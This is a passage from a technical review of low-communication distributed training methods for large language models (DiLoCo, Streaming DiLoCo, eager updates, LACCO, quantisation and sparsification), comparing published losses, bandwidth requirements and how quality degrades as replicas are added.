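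Dimlioglu and colleagues tested this on very small networks, including a two-layer text classifier, with four replicas that synchronised every five steps. The formula explains the drift, but because they used plain SGD, it cannot predict the size of the drift for a large model trained with AdamW.

Besides drifting randomly, the replicas move together towards lower loss during a round. This shared movement grows in proportion to H as long as the gradient keeps pointing roughly the same way, so at first it outgrows the random drift. In the 2023 experiments, the outer gradients of different replicas were indeed more alike at longer intervals, within the range of 250 to 1,000 steps. At very short intervals, the outer gradients are small and noisy. If the interval is too long, averaging the replicas' weights gives a worse model.

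Charles and colleagues tested intervals of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps with several model sizes and numbers of replicas. An interval of 1 step gave the highest loss for every model size. From 5 steps upward, the losses were fairly close and rose slowly as the interval grew.

Data-parallel training also synchronises at every step, so the poor result at H = 1 does not mean that frequent synchronisation is harmful. DiLoCo with H = 1 differs from data-parallel training because each replica runs AdamW on the noisier gradient from its own part of the batch, and the sites average the resulting weight changes instead of the gradients. The outer momentum then acts at every step, on top of AdamW's own momentum. The test also somewhat disadvantaged H = 1, because the researchers kept the batch size and inner learning rate that had worked best at H = 30 and retuned only the outer learning rate.

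The retuning showed that the best outer learning rate increases with both H and the number of replicas but hardly depends on model size, so a developer can find a good value on a small model and use it for a large one. Charles and colleagues note that one might expect longer intervals to need smaller outer steps, since the replicas diverge more.

Douillard and colleagues report exact losses for two replicas in their Streaming DiLoCo experiments, which trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Both DiLoCo columns come from a version that also compresses the traffic and sends it while computation continues. The two columns therefore differ only in the interval, but any gap between them and data-parallel training also includes the effects of compression and of sending during computation.

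| Parameters | Data-parallel | H = 30 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.56 |
| 100 million | 3.19 | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| 200 million | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.00 |
| 300 million | 2.80 | 2.81 | 2.83 |
| 500 million | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.69 |
| 1 billion | 2.49 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| 4 billion | 2.25 | not run | 2.26 |

The quality penalty at H = 100 shrinks from 0.05 for the smallest model to 0.01 for the two largest. But lengthening the interval from 30 to 100 steps raises the penalty by 0.01 to 0.03 at every model size, with no clear trend. Charles and colleagues' wider sweep is better evidence that larger models tolerate longer intervals, because the loss rose less steeply with H in larger models.

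Their penalties also look small next to those from much longer intervals. In the 2023 paper's test with eight replicas and 150 million parameters, raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9%, or loss by about 0.03. The early experiments that Scher and Thiergart reviewed showed a visible penalty at H = 500 even with 1.1 billion parameters.

It is not clear why larger models should tolerate longer intervals. Douillard and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the weights of larger models interfere less when averaged, as other researchers had found when merging separately trained models. Their later measurements do not obviously support this. In the Streaming DiLoCo runs, the outer gradients of different replicas were almost unrelated in direction for most of training, and they were less alike in larger models. Unrelated changes do not cancel one another, so the suggestion could still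 be right. But without a tested explanation, expecting a trillion-parameter model to do well at H = 300 means extending a trend from models hundreds of times smaller.

The best interval also depends on the link's bandwidth. For the 405-billion-parameter model at 100 Gbps, raising H from 100 to 300 increases utilisation only from 98% to 99%, which is hardly worth even a small rise in loss. At 1 Gbps, the same change increases utilisation from 29% to 55%, so the run processes almost twice as many tokens in the same time.

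### Changing the interval during a run

The best interval may also change during training. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, so each step moves the weights less and the replicas drift apart more slowly. An earlier method, the Quadratic Synchronization Rule, therefore makes H proportional to one over the square of the learning rate.

*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the interval according to how the replicas are behaving. At the end of each round, its controller calculates two numbers from the outer gradients. The first is their average squared length, which measures how far the replicas have moved. The second measures how much of that movement remains after averaging. It equals M if all the outer gradients are identical, 1 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other, and 0 if they cancel out completely.

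The controller compares both numbers with their values in earlier rounds, after allowing for changes in the learning rate. If they look normal, it tries a longer interval. If the replicas have moved unusually far, or if more of their movement cancels out, it shortens the interval, and in severe cases it does so immediately. These checks require the sites to exchange only a few extra numbers.

A longer round also requires different settings for the outer optimizer. With μ = 0.9, each round's contribution to the momentum fades by 10% per round, so if rounds become 50% longer, the same fading takes 50% more steps. AutoLoCo therefore raises μ to the power ρ, where ρ is the sum of the inner learning rates over the new interval divided by the sum over the standard one. For ρ = 1.5, the momentum falls from 0.9 to about 0.85 and the outer learning rate rises about 2.2-fold, unless it reaches a preset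 limit. The learning rate rises partly to make up for the weaker momentum and partly because the interval is longer. This is consistent with Charles and colleagues' finding that longer intervals need a higher outer learning rate.

He and colleagues trained a 215-million-parameter model for 50,000 steps with eight replicas and about a million tokens per step:

| Method | Synchronisations | Validation loss |
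|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 50,000 | 2.723 |
| DiLoCo, H = 500 | 100 | 2.802 |
| AutoLoCo | 73 | 2.784 |
| Linearly growing interval | 100 | 2.869 |
| Quadratic Synchronization Rule | 41 | 2.879 |

AutoLoCo synchronised 27% less often than DiLoCo and reached a slightly lower loss, but its loss was still 0.06 higher than that of data-parallel training. The last two methods used plain weight averaging without outer momentum, so their poor results may have little to do with how they chose the interval.

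In a separate test of AutoLoCo with four replicas, changing only the interval saved the same 27% of synchronisations but gave a slightly higher loss than DiLoCo, at 2.831 against 2.825. Adjusting the momentum as well raised the loss to 2.848, and then adding the higher outer learning rate lowered it to 2.812. The improvement in loss therefore came from the outer optimizer's settings, and a fixed-interval run with better settings might have improved as much.

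Because U depends on the product of H and W, a developer who synchronises 27% less often can use about 27% less bandwidth. This is a much smaller saving than going from H = 1 to H = 100. In the eight-replica run, the time spent at synchronisation points fell by only 13%, from 40.7 to 35.5 minutes.

He and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 16 replicas on separate machines, each receiving about 1.3 to 1.5 Gbps. AutoLoCo synchronised 49 times instead of 65 and finished in 6.5 hours instead of 7.2. The 44 minutes saved are a rough check on the bandwidth arithmetic. Each exchange involved 16 gigabytes of weight changes, and if every machine sent nearly two copies of them, as in a one-way ring, 16 fewer exchanges would save 44 to 51 minutes.

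AutoLoCo's loss on held-out text was also lower, at 0.877 against 0.902 for DiLoCo. With eight replicas, AutoLoCo came within 0.002 of data-parallel training, while DiLoCo was 0.037 behind. But He and colleagues took DiLoCo's settings from earlier work, so poor tuning for this task may explain some of its penalty.

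## Overlapping and compressing the traffic

Plain DiLoCo alternates between computing and sending data, so either the chips or the link is always idle. A developer can remove most of this waste by sending data while the chips compute. They can also send less data, either by using fewer bits for each number or by leaving most of the numbers out. In theory, all of these savings multiply with the saving from a long synchronisation interval, but most of these methods reduce model quality somewhat.

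### Sending the model in fragments

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model's layers into *fragments* that synchronise in turn. Each fragment still trains for H steps between its own synchronisations. With H = 100 and two fragments, the first synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. When a fragment is due, each site does the following:

1. It starts sending the fragment's outer gradient and carries on training the whole model.
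2. A few steps later, when the average over all sites is ready, it applies the outer optimizer to the fragment's weights from the last synchronisation.
3. It blends the result with its own copy of the fragment, which has changed in the meantime. Douillard and colleagues tried a half-and-half blend and also tried discarding the local changes.

Sending the model in fragments reduces the peak bandwidth because the link never has to carry the whole model in one burst. In the experiments, a 24-layer model with 1 billion parameters had eight fragments of three layers each, so each burst was an eighth of the size. The total traffic stays the same, but a small burst can finish within a step or two of training, so the chips don't have to stop for it.

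The average arrives late, as an update to weights that the sites have since changed. In tests with 500 million parameters and two replicas, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, or about 0.005. Douillard and colleagues recommend at most 5 steps, because longer delays added little speed in their simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model. Their main experiments used a delay of one step. All the layers must keep training while they wait to synchronise. Freezing the layers that were not about to synchronise, as another method does, raised the loss by 20%.

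Large models need less delay than small ones to keep the link busy, because they have more fragments. With P fragments, one is due to synchronise every H/P steps, so the link can stay busy if each transfer takes that long. At H = 100, the 500-million-parameter model, whose 18 layers form 6 fragments, needs a delay of about 17 steps. A 100-billion-parameter model with 108 layers has 36 fragments and needs a delay of about 3 steps. If larger models tolerate delay as well as the 500-million-parameter model did, a large run can use almost all of its link's capacity with short delays alone. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses a similar schedule, in which a different fragment is due at every step and has two steps to synchronise.

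### Overlapping a whole round

A model with few fragments needs a longer delay to fill the link. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) lets the transfer take an entire round of H steps. In the simplest version, called *delayed*, each site ends a round by applying the average outer gradient from the previous round.

The *eager* version corrects part of this average. A site already knows its own latest outer gradient, so it uses that in place of its old one and takes only the other sites' contributions from the previous round. With M sites, site m applies

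(1/M) · (its own new outer gradient + the sum of the other sites' old ones).

For a single weight, suppose two sites had outer gradients of 0.10 and 0.04 in the previous round and 0.06 and 0.02 in the latest round. DiLoCo would wait for the exchange and apply the latest average, 0.04. The delayed version applies the previous average, 0.07. In the eager version, each site averages its own latest gradient with the other site's previous one, so the first applies (0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.05 and the second applies (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06. Both are closer to 0.04 than the delayed update is, but they differ, so the replicas are no longer identical after an outer step.

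Kale and colleagues compared the versions on a 500-million-parameter model with two replicas, H = 30 and a step time of 0.08 seconds:

| Overlap | Time available for sending | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.67 |
| One step | 0.08 seconds | 2.67 |
| One round, delayed | 2.4 seconds | 3.01 |
| One round, delayed, with a lower outer learning rate | 2.4 seconds | 2.73 |
| One round, eager | 2.4 seconds | 2.69 |
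| Two rounds, eager | 4.8 seconds | 2.73 |

At 1 billion parameters, eager updates gave a loss of 2.50 with H = 30 and 2.52 with H = 100, compared with 2.49 for data-parallel training. The comparison between the two intervals is unreliable for the four smallest models, because their published losses and all three benchmark scores are identical at both intervals, which looks like a copying error.

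Eager updates work much worse with more replicas. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) retested them on a 134-million-parameter model with H = 30, keeping the total batch the same as the number of replicas grew. The last column shows the paper's own method, LACCO.

| Replicas | DiLoCo, no overlap | Delayed | Eager | LACCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.941 | 3.027 | 2.946 | 2.953 |
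| 4 | 2.961 | 3.117 | 3.020 | 2.988 |
| 8 | 3.029 | 3.209 | 3.183 | 3.054 |
| 16 | 3.143 | 3.353 | 3.445 | 3.154 |

Half of the eager average is fresh with two replicas, but only a sixteenth is fresh with 16, and each replica also applies a slightly different update. With 16 replicas, the eager loss was 0.30 above DiLoCo's and also higher than that of the simple delayed version. The model was tiny and each replica processed only four text sequences per step, so the size of the penalty may not carry over to real runs. With 500 million parameters and four replicas, the penalty was only 0.02. Kale and colleagues tested only two replicas, which is the easiest case for their method.

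LACCO avoids the disagreement between replicas because all sites apply the same averages. Each site keeps two versions of the weights and trains them in alternate rounds. While one version trains, the outer gradient from the other travels over the link. With four replicas and 500 million parameters, LACCO's loss was 2.561, against 2.557 for DiLoCo and 2.558 for data-parallel training. The advantage over eager updates shrinks at longer intervals. With the 134-million-parameter model, four replicas and H = 75, LACCO's loss was 3.103 and the eager version's was 3.114, while DiLoCo without overlap reached 3.016.

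*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) overlaps the averaging in another way. At the end of a round, each site takes the outer step using only its own outer gradient and begins training from the result. The sites average these results in the background, and the next outer step starts from that average. With 1.5 billion parameters, eight replicas and H = 100, this raised perplexity after 30 billion tokens from DiLoCo's 15.52 to 15.91, or the loss by about 0.025. In a simulation with links of 200 megabits per second, it kept the chips busy 100% of the time, compared with 53% for DiLoCo. A run would process nearly twice as many tokens in the same time, which should lower the loss by far more than 0.025 in most cases. Here too, the penalty grew with the number of replicas. After 10 billion tokens, it was 0.04 with eight replicas and 0.07 with 16.

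Most utilisation figures for these methods come from simulations, but Kopyshevskiy and colleagues also timed real rounds. They trained the 500-million-parameter model with four replicas and H = 30, so each round had 51.6 seconds of computing:

| Link | DiLoCo, time per round | DiLoCo, U | LACCO, time per round | LACCO, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Gbps | 101.2 seconds | 51% | 53.6 seconds | 96% |
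| 1 Gbps | 76.4 seconds | 68% | 53.1 seconds | 97% |
| 5 Gbps | 56.7 seconds | 91% | 53.0 seconds | 97% |

These measurements agree with simple arithmetic. At 0.5 Gbps the exchange took 49.4 seconds, and sending 500 million 32-bit numbers around a one-way ring of four sites should take 48 seconds.

### Fewer bits per number

Computers usually store gradients with 16 or 32 bits per number. *Quantisation* means sending each number with fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the traffic, and using 4 cuts it to a quarter.

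Douillard and colleagues used a 4-bit format that stores only a sign, in one bit, and the exponent of a power of two, in the other three. An outer gradient entry of 0.10 becomes 0.125 and one of 0.04 becomes about 0.031, so their average is 0.078 instead of 0.07. Such crude rounding does little harm, probably because the errors of different entries and sites mostly point in different directions and each outer gradient is already noisy. The sites round only what they send, and they compute gradients and add up the received values at 32 bits.

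In the 500-million-parameter tests with two replicas, reducing precision from 32 bits to 4 bits did not noticeably change the loss. Kale and colleagues repeated the test with one-step, delayed and eager overlap, and the loss always stayed within 0.12%, or about 0.003, of its full-precision value. That is less than the increase in loss from lengthening the interval from 30 to 100 steps.

Sending 4-bit instead of 16-bit values cuts traffic fourfold between two sites, but the saving may not carry over to more sites. The partial sums in a ring all-reduce don't fit in 4 bits, even if each site's own values do. The sites can pass round everyone's original 4-bit values instead, but then each link carries more copies as sites join. In a two-way ring of M sites, each link carries 4·(M−1)/2 bits per parameter in each direction, compared with 16·(M−1)/M for an ordinary 16-bit all-reduce. The saving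 falls to twofold at four sites and disappears at eight, and with 23 sites the 4-bit version would send almost three times as much as the 16-bit one. The sites could also round the partial sum again at each hop, which keeps the full saving but adds a new error each time.

Some researchers have compressed the traffic to as little as one bit per number. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), nobody has yet shown that this works at scale.

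### Sending only the largest entries

The other way to shrink the traffic is *sparsification*, which means sending only some of the entries, either a random subset or the largest ones (top-k selection). Douillard and colleagues tried both on the 500-million-parameter model with two replicas, setting the unsent values to zero. The loss was significantly worse than with low-precision numbers, especially with random selection.

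Dropped values need not be lost, however. With *error feedback*, each site stores what it did not send and adds it to the next round's outer gradient. Let Δ be the new outer gradient, e the stored remainder and C the compression rule. The site computes

p = Δ + e, sends C(p), and then stores e ← p − C(p).

Suppose a site sends only the largest of four entries. In the first round the entries are 0.10, 0.04, −0.02 and 0.01, so it sends 0.10 and stores the rest. In the second round the new entries are 0.01, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.02. Adding the stored values gives 0.01, 0.07, −0.04 and 0.03, so the site sends 0.07, which includes the 0.04 from the first round, one round late. The same procedure recovers rounding errors from quantisation.

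Error feedback therefore delays information that would otherwise be lost, and the delay can be long. If the sites send 1% of the entries per round, each entry is sent once every 100 rounds on average, which is once every 10,000 steps with H = 100 steps between rounds. The sites send fast-growing entries sooner, while the slowest-growing ones wait much longer.

Each site also has to identify the entries it sends, because sites usually pick different ones. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits for this. The table assumes 4 bits for each value sent.

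| Share of entries sent | Bits per parameter for values | Bits per parameter for positions | Total | Saving relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4× |
| 25% | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 | 9× |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 33× |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 132× |

Sending a quarter of the entries reduces the traffic by a factor of about 2.2, not 4, because their positions must be sent too. Epoch AI estimates that moving from 8 bits to 4 bits and sending 25% of the entries would allow a model eight times larger on the same links. That estimate leaves out the positions, and including them brings the gain closer to 4.4 times.

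Several methods build on these ideas:

- *DeMo* ("decoupled momentum"), from Nous Research, sends the larger updates first and lets the small ones accumulate until they matter. It picks out the fast-changing components with a discrete cosine transform, the kind of operation that image compression uses. Every site receives every other site's message, so its traffic also grows as sites join.
- *SparseLoCo* adds sparsification and quantisation to DiLoCo. It is the method behind Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet.
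- *MuLoCo* combines quantisation, sparsification and DiLoCo, and uses Muon in place of AdamW.

An earlier method, CocktailSGD, combined quantisation and sparsification for models of up to 20 billion parameters, but only in fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence for pre-training. Epoch AI judges that many of these bandwidth-saving techniques moderately reduce model quality. It notes that many are untested at scale or together, and expects some to fail. It is still optimistic that bandwidth won't soon limit training over the internet, because so many techniques are left to try.

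### The 405-billion-parameter example with everything combined

With perfect overlap, the chips stay fully busy as long as the link has at least DiLoCo's matching bandwidth, N·b / (H·t). At 4 bits per parameter, each exchange for the 405-billion-parameter model is 1.62 terabits. At H = 100 and 26 seconds per step, a round lasts 2,600 seconds, so the link needs 0.62 Gbps. For two sites, the table shows how the requirement falls from the figures in the previous sections.

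| Method | Bandwidth | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits, perfect overlap | 250 Gbps | 100% |
| H = 100, 16 bits, no overlap | 47 Gbps | 95% |
| H = 100, 4 bits, no overlap | 12 Gbps | 95% |
| H = 100, 4 bits, fragments with one step of delay | 1.5 Gbps | 100% |
| H = 100, 4 bits, full overlap | 0.62 Gbps | 100% |

The fourth row assumes fragments of three layers. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, which makes 42 fragments of about 39 gigabits each. The link has one step, or 26 seconds, to send each fragment. A fragment is due about every 2.4 steps, so a delay of about three steps would be enough to reach the last row. That is shorter than the delays that did no noticeable harm at 500 million parameters, so a run of this size would not need eager updates.

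The required bandwidth still depends on the step time. At Scher and Thiergart's 6.2 seconds, it is 2.6 Gbps. For DeepSeek v3, the formula gives about 1.3 Gbps. Douillard and colleagues simulated training this model with one step of delay and got close to 100% utilisation at 4 Gbps, compared with 1 Tbps for data-parallel training. For the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, the formula gives 600 Gbps between neighbouring sites instead of 4.8 Pbps, if the 23 sites can keep their partial sums at 4 bits.

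Checking published simulations against this formula can reveal that they are too optimistic. For a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps, H = 100 and 4 bits, Kale and colleagues report 99% utilisation at 0.4 Gbps with eager updates. But the sites must exchange 400 gigabits every 490 seconds, which takes at least 0.8 Gbps. The method should therefore need about 580 times less bandwidth than data-parallel training, rather than the 1,177 times they claim.

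With full overlap, the link carries data all the time, so its average traffic equals its peak rate and a rule could set the same limit on either. The link has no spare capacity, so below 0.62 Gbps the training speed falls in proportion to the bandwidth. A cap of 100 megabits per second would leave 16% utilisation. To get back to 100%, the developer could raise H to about 620 or send fewer entries. If the positions of the sent entries were encoded in the theoretical minimum number of bits, sending 25% of entries would lower the requirement at H = 100 from 0.62 to 0.28 Gbps, and sending 1% would lower it to about 19 megabits per second. A developer could only use such settings if the quality penalty were acceptable, and most of them have no published test near this size.

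### What researchers have tested together

The table lists the experiments above that come closest to the full combination. The penalty is the rise in loss relative to data-parallel training on the same number of tokens.

| Experiment | Parameters | Replicas | H | Overlap | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 4 billion | 2 | 100 | Fragments, one step | 4 | 0.01 |
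| Douillard and colleagues | 1 billion | 4 | 100 | Fragments, one step | 4 | 0.04 |
| Kale and colleagues | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | Fragments, one round, eager | 4 | 0.02 |
| Koneputugodage and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 8 | 100 | One round | Uncompressed | 0.07 |
| Kopyshevskiy and colleagues | 500 million | 4 | 30 | One round, LACCO | Uncompressed | 0.003 |

The methods in the first three rows sent about 400 times less data than data-parallel training, a factor of 100 from the synchronisation interval and 4 from the number format. The eager result is for 25 billion training tokens, and with 250 billion the penalty fell to 0.01. Eager updates work slightly worse with fragments. At 500 million parameters, they gave a loss of 2.69 when the whole model synchronised at once and 2.71 when it synchronised in fragments. Without overlap, fragments made no notable difference.

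In all of these tests, changing the number format hurt training the least, and a delay of a few steps hurt it only slightly more. A delay of a whole round was worse, particularly with many replicas, and dropping entries without carrying them forward was the worst. The 0.62 Gbps example relies mainly on the first two methods and on H = 100. But the largest model in the table has 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and it ran with only two replicas.

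## How model quality falls as sites are added

Most of the smallest penalties in the experiments above came from runs with only two replicas. In almost every published test, the penalty rises with the number of replicas, so a developer who needs 10 or 20 sites to find enough electricity faces a harder problem. The penalty is smaller for larger models, but the careful measurements stop at about 10 billion parameters, and the curves fitted to them give conflicting predictions beyond that size.

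### Why more replicas hurt

The usual comparison fixes the token budget and the total batch, so each of M replicas processes 1/M of the batch at every step. For one step of plain SGD, the split would do no harm, because the average of the replicas' updates equals the update from the average gradient. AdamW breaks this equality by dividing each entry of the gradient by its recent typical size. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the replicas therefore depart from data-parallel training on the first step, even if they start from identical weights and train on the same kind of text.

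Ignoring momentum, suppose one weight has a true gradient of 0.1, and the gradient measured over the whole batch has noise of 0.1. The measured gradient's typical size is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, so the average step is 0.1/0.14 = 0.71 times the learning rate. With eight replicas, each processes an eighth of the batch, so its noise is √8 times larger, or 0.28. The typical size rises to 0.30 and the average step falls to 0.33 times the learning rate. Averaging the replicas removes much of the noise, but the step is still less than half as long as with the whole batch. A higher learning rate would help this weight. But a weight with a true gradient of 1.0 and the same noise loses only 3% of its step, so no single learning rate corrects both.

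The replicas also drift further apart as their number, M, grows. The drift formula of Dimlioglu and colleagues contains the factor σ²·(1 − 1/M). With a fixed total batch, the noise variance σ² is proportional to M, so the variance of the gap between a replica and the average is proportional to M − 1. This variance is seven times larger with eight replicas than with two. Averaging does not fully undo this. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) analyses DiLoCo with plain SGD as both optimizers and concludes that several replicas generate more noise than one at the same total batch and learning rates.

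Averaging also dilutes each replica's progress. Tests in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* confirmed that the replicas' outer gradients are almost at right angles to one another. If each gradient has length R, the average across M replicas has length about R/√M, which is 35% of R with eight replicas and 25% with 16. Much of the lost length is noise, but averaging also shrinks progress that only one replica has made to 1/M of its size.

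Belilovsky and colleagues put these effects into one formula. Let d be the average movement of a data-parallel run over H steps, Δ the average of the replicas' movements, and α a constant that rescales it, much like a learning rate. Along any one direction, the expected squared error is

(α·mean(Δ) − d)² + α²·variance(Δ).

The first term is called the *mean mismatch* and the second the *stochastic error*. The shortened AdamW steps are part of the mean mismatch, which averaging cannot remove because all the replicas share it.

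### Measurements from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes on 20 tokens per parameter, with H = 30 and up to eight replicas. For every combination, they swept the batch size and learning rates and kept the lowest loss. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above or below that of data-parallel training.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
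|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | −0.2% | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

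With eight replicas, the quality penalty fell from 0.136 to 0.025 as the model grew about 70-fold. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with two replicas did slightly better than data-parallel training.

The M = 1 column shows that that small advantage comes from DiLoCo's outer momentum. With one replica, DiLoCo exchanges nothing between sites but still applies the outer momentum every 30 steps, and this alone lowered the loss at every size. A developer with a single site could do the same, so data-parallel training is a slightly weak baseline for judging how much extra sites reduce quality. Compared with one DiLoCo replica, eight replicas had a loss 4.0% higher at 35 million parameters and 1.5% higher at 2.4 billion.

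Measured this way, the loss rises almost in proportion to M − 1. At 2.4 billion parameters, runs with two, four and eight replicas were 0.006, 0.015 and 0.034 worse than a run with one, or about 0.005 for each extra replica. At 35 million parameters, each extra replica added between 0.020 and 0.026. This pattern resembles the M − 1 in the drift formula, but three points per model are too few to establish a link.

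The comparison also depends on batch size. The best total batch for DiLoCo grew roughly as M^0.34, where M is the number of replicas, so eight replicas worked best with about twice the total batch of one, and each received about a quarter as much text per step. Data-parallel training did best with smaller batches, and its loss rose quickly as the batch grew beyond its best size. With large enough batches, it did worse than DiLoCo with two or four replicas, and eventually worse than DiLoCo with eight. The table compares each method at its own best batch size, so it overstates DiLoCo's penalty for developers who must use large batches to train quickly.

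Charles and colleagues also trained some models on 4 and 16 times as many tokens, with up to four replicas, and the gaps between the methods looked much the same.

### The tests at 4 and 10 billion parameters

For two larger models, Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings from the smaller ones and ran DiLoCo with up to four replicas. The percentages here come from the published losses:

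| Parameters | Data-parallel | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 (−0.22%) | 2.220 (−0.18%) | 2.230 (+0.27%) |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 (−0.19%) | 2.086 (−0.19%) | 2.096 (+0.29%) |

With four replicas, the penalty shrinks steadily across the smaller models and then stops shrinking. It is 0.26% at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion, or 0.006 in loss each time. The 4 billion figure is corrected from the paper's +0.18%, which does not match the losses it reports and may have been copied by mistake from the neighbouring −0.18%.

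Imperfect settings could explain this. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings in two ways, which gave losses of 2.103 and 2.086 for one replica at 10 billion parameters, a difference almost three times the four-replica penalty. The data-parallel runs used only one set of predictions, so they may also have been poorly tuned. The study did not include eight-replica runs at these sizes.

### Two fits that disagree

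To predict the loss of larger models, Charles and colleagues fitted power laws in the number of parameters N. One set has a separate curve for each number of replicas:

- data-parallel: L = 18.129·N^(−0.0953)
- M = 4: L = 19.762·N^(−0.0992)
- M = 8: L = 21.051·N^(−0.1018)

The other is a single joint curve for all the DiLoCo runs:

L = 19.226·N^(−0.0985)·M^0.0116.

Dividing the separate curve for M = 8 by the data-parallel curve gives 1.161·N^(−0.0065). This ratio falls to 1, meaning no penalty, at about 10 billion parameters. Because the published exponents are rounded to four decimal places, the crossing could be anywhere from 7 to 14 billion. For M = 4 the crossing is at about 4 billion.

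In the joint fit, the loss with eight replicas is 8^0.0116 = 1.024 times the loss with one, a penalty of 2.4% at any model size. Measured against data-parallel training, the penalty shrinks as the parameter count N grows, because data-parallel loss falls a little more slowly with N. For eight replicas it reaches zero near 180 billion parameters, though rounding makes this figure very uncertain.

The four-replica runs test both fits. The table shows the penalty relative to data-parallel training, and the fitted values are accurate to about 0.2 percentage points.

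| Parameters | Measured | Separate fits | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 billion | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.6% |
| 4 billion | +0.3% | 0.0% | +0.4% |
| 10 billion | +0.3% | −0.4% | +0.1% |

The separate fits are too optimistic at 10 billion parameters. They predict that four replicas would do better than data-parallel training, but four replicas did worse. The joint fit is closer, but its penalty also shrinks faster than the measured one.

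Both fits also underestimate the loss by far more than the penalty they are supposed to predict. At 10 billion parameters, the data-parallel fit gives a loss of 2.02, but the real run reached 2.09, 3.5% higher. The four-replica fit gives 2.01, but the run reached 2.10. A pure power law falls towards zero as the model grows, but no model can predict text perfectly, so the real curve has to flatten.

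Charles and colleagues therefore tried formulas with a constant floor C. After fitting them without the 2.4-billion-parameter results, they checked how well each one predicted those results. The best was

L = A·N^(α + β·M) + C,

with an average error of 0.25%, compared with 0.44% for the joint power law. If β is positive, meaning that extra replicas raise the loss, this formula gives a penalty that shrinks as very large models grow but never reaches zero. An average error of 0.25% is still as large as the whole penalty for four replicas, so the test cannot settle the matter.

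At 240 billion parameters, a hundred times the size of the largest tuned model, the separate fits predict a loss 2.1% lower with eight replicas than with data-parallel training. The joint fit predicts about the same loss for both. The separate fits look wrong at this scale, because they also imply that eight replicas beat one replica with the same outer optimizer above roughly 25 billion parameters, and no known mechanism explains why splitting the batch would help. A cautious estimate for eight replicas at 240 billion parameters is a penalty between zero and about 1% of the loss. The 1% figure was measured at 2.4 billion parameters, and the penalty has not grown noticeably with model size in any of these runs.

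### More than eight replicas

A power law in M also has the weakness of assuming that every doubling of the replicas raises the loss by the same percentage, which is 0.8% in the joint fit. In Charles and colleagues' own data, each doubling raises the loss by more than the one before at six of the seven model sizes. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss rises 0.3% from one to two replicas, 0.4% from two to four and 0.8% from four to eight. Epoch AI made a similar assumption when it estimated that using eight replicas is equivalent to a 1.5-fold cut in training compute and, naively, that 10,000 would need six times the compute. For a model of fixed size, 10,000 replicas would probably need much more than that.

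Tests with more replicas support this. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, ran DiLoCo on a 134-million-parameter model with H = 30. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 3.18. DiLoCo reached 3.30 with eight replicas, 3.40 with 16 and 3.53 with 32, so its loss was 3.8% higher than data-parallel training's with eight replicas and 11% higher with 32. Between eight and 32 replicas, DiLoCo's loss rose 7%, compared with only 1.6% in the joint fit. With 551 million parameters, DiLoCo matched data-parallel training with eight replicas, and its loss was about 1% higher with 16.

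Part of that improvement may come from the longer run rather than the larger model. Every run used a total batch of 2 million tokens, so the small model trained for only about 1,300 steps and its replicas synchronised fewer than 50 times. The larger model had about four times as many synchronisation rounds. The fixed batch may also have been too large for data-parallel training to perform at its best, which would explain why eight replicas matched it here but were 1.7% behind in Charles and colleagues' test at 550 million parameters.

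The largest number of replicas (M) in any controlled language-model test appears to be 128, in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 178-million-parameter model with a total batch of 524,000 tokens, so at M = 128 each replica saw about 4,000 tokens per step, or two text sequences. Plain DiLoCo got steadily worse as the number of replicas increased. The table shows how quickly the number of replicas in controlled tests falls as models grow.

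| Parameters | Most replicas | Test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 178 million | 128 | Horoi and colleagues | Loss |
| 551 million | 16 | Cagnasso and colleagues | Loss |
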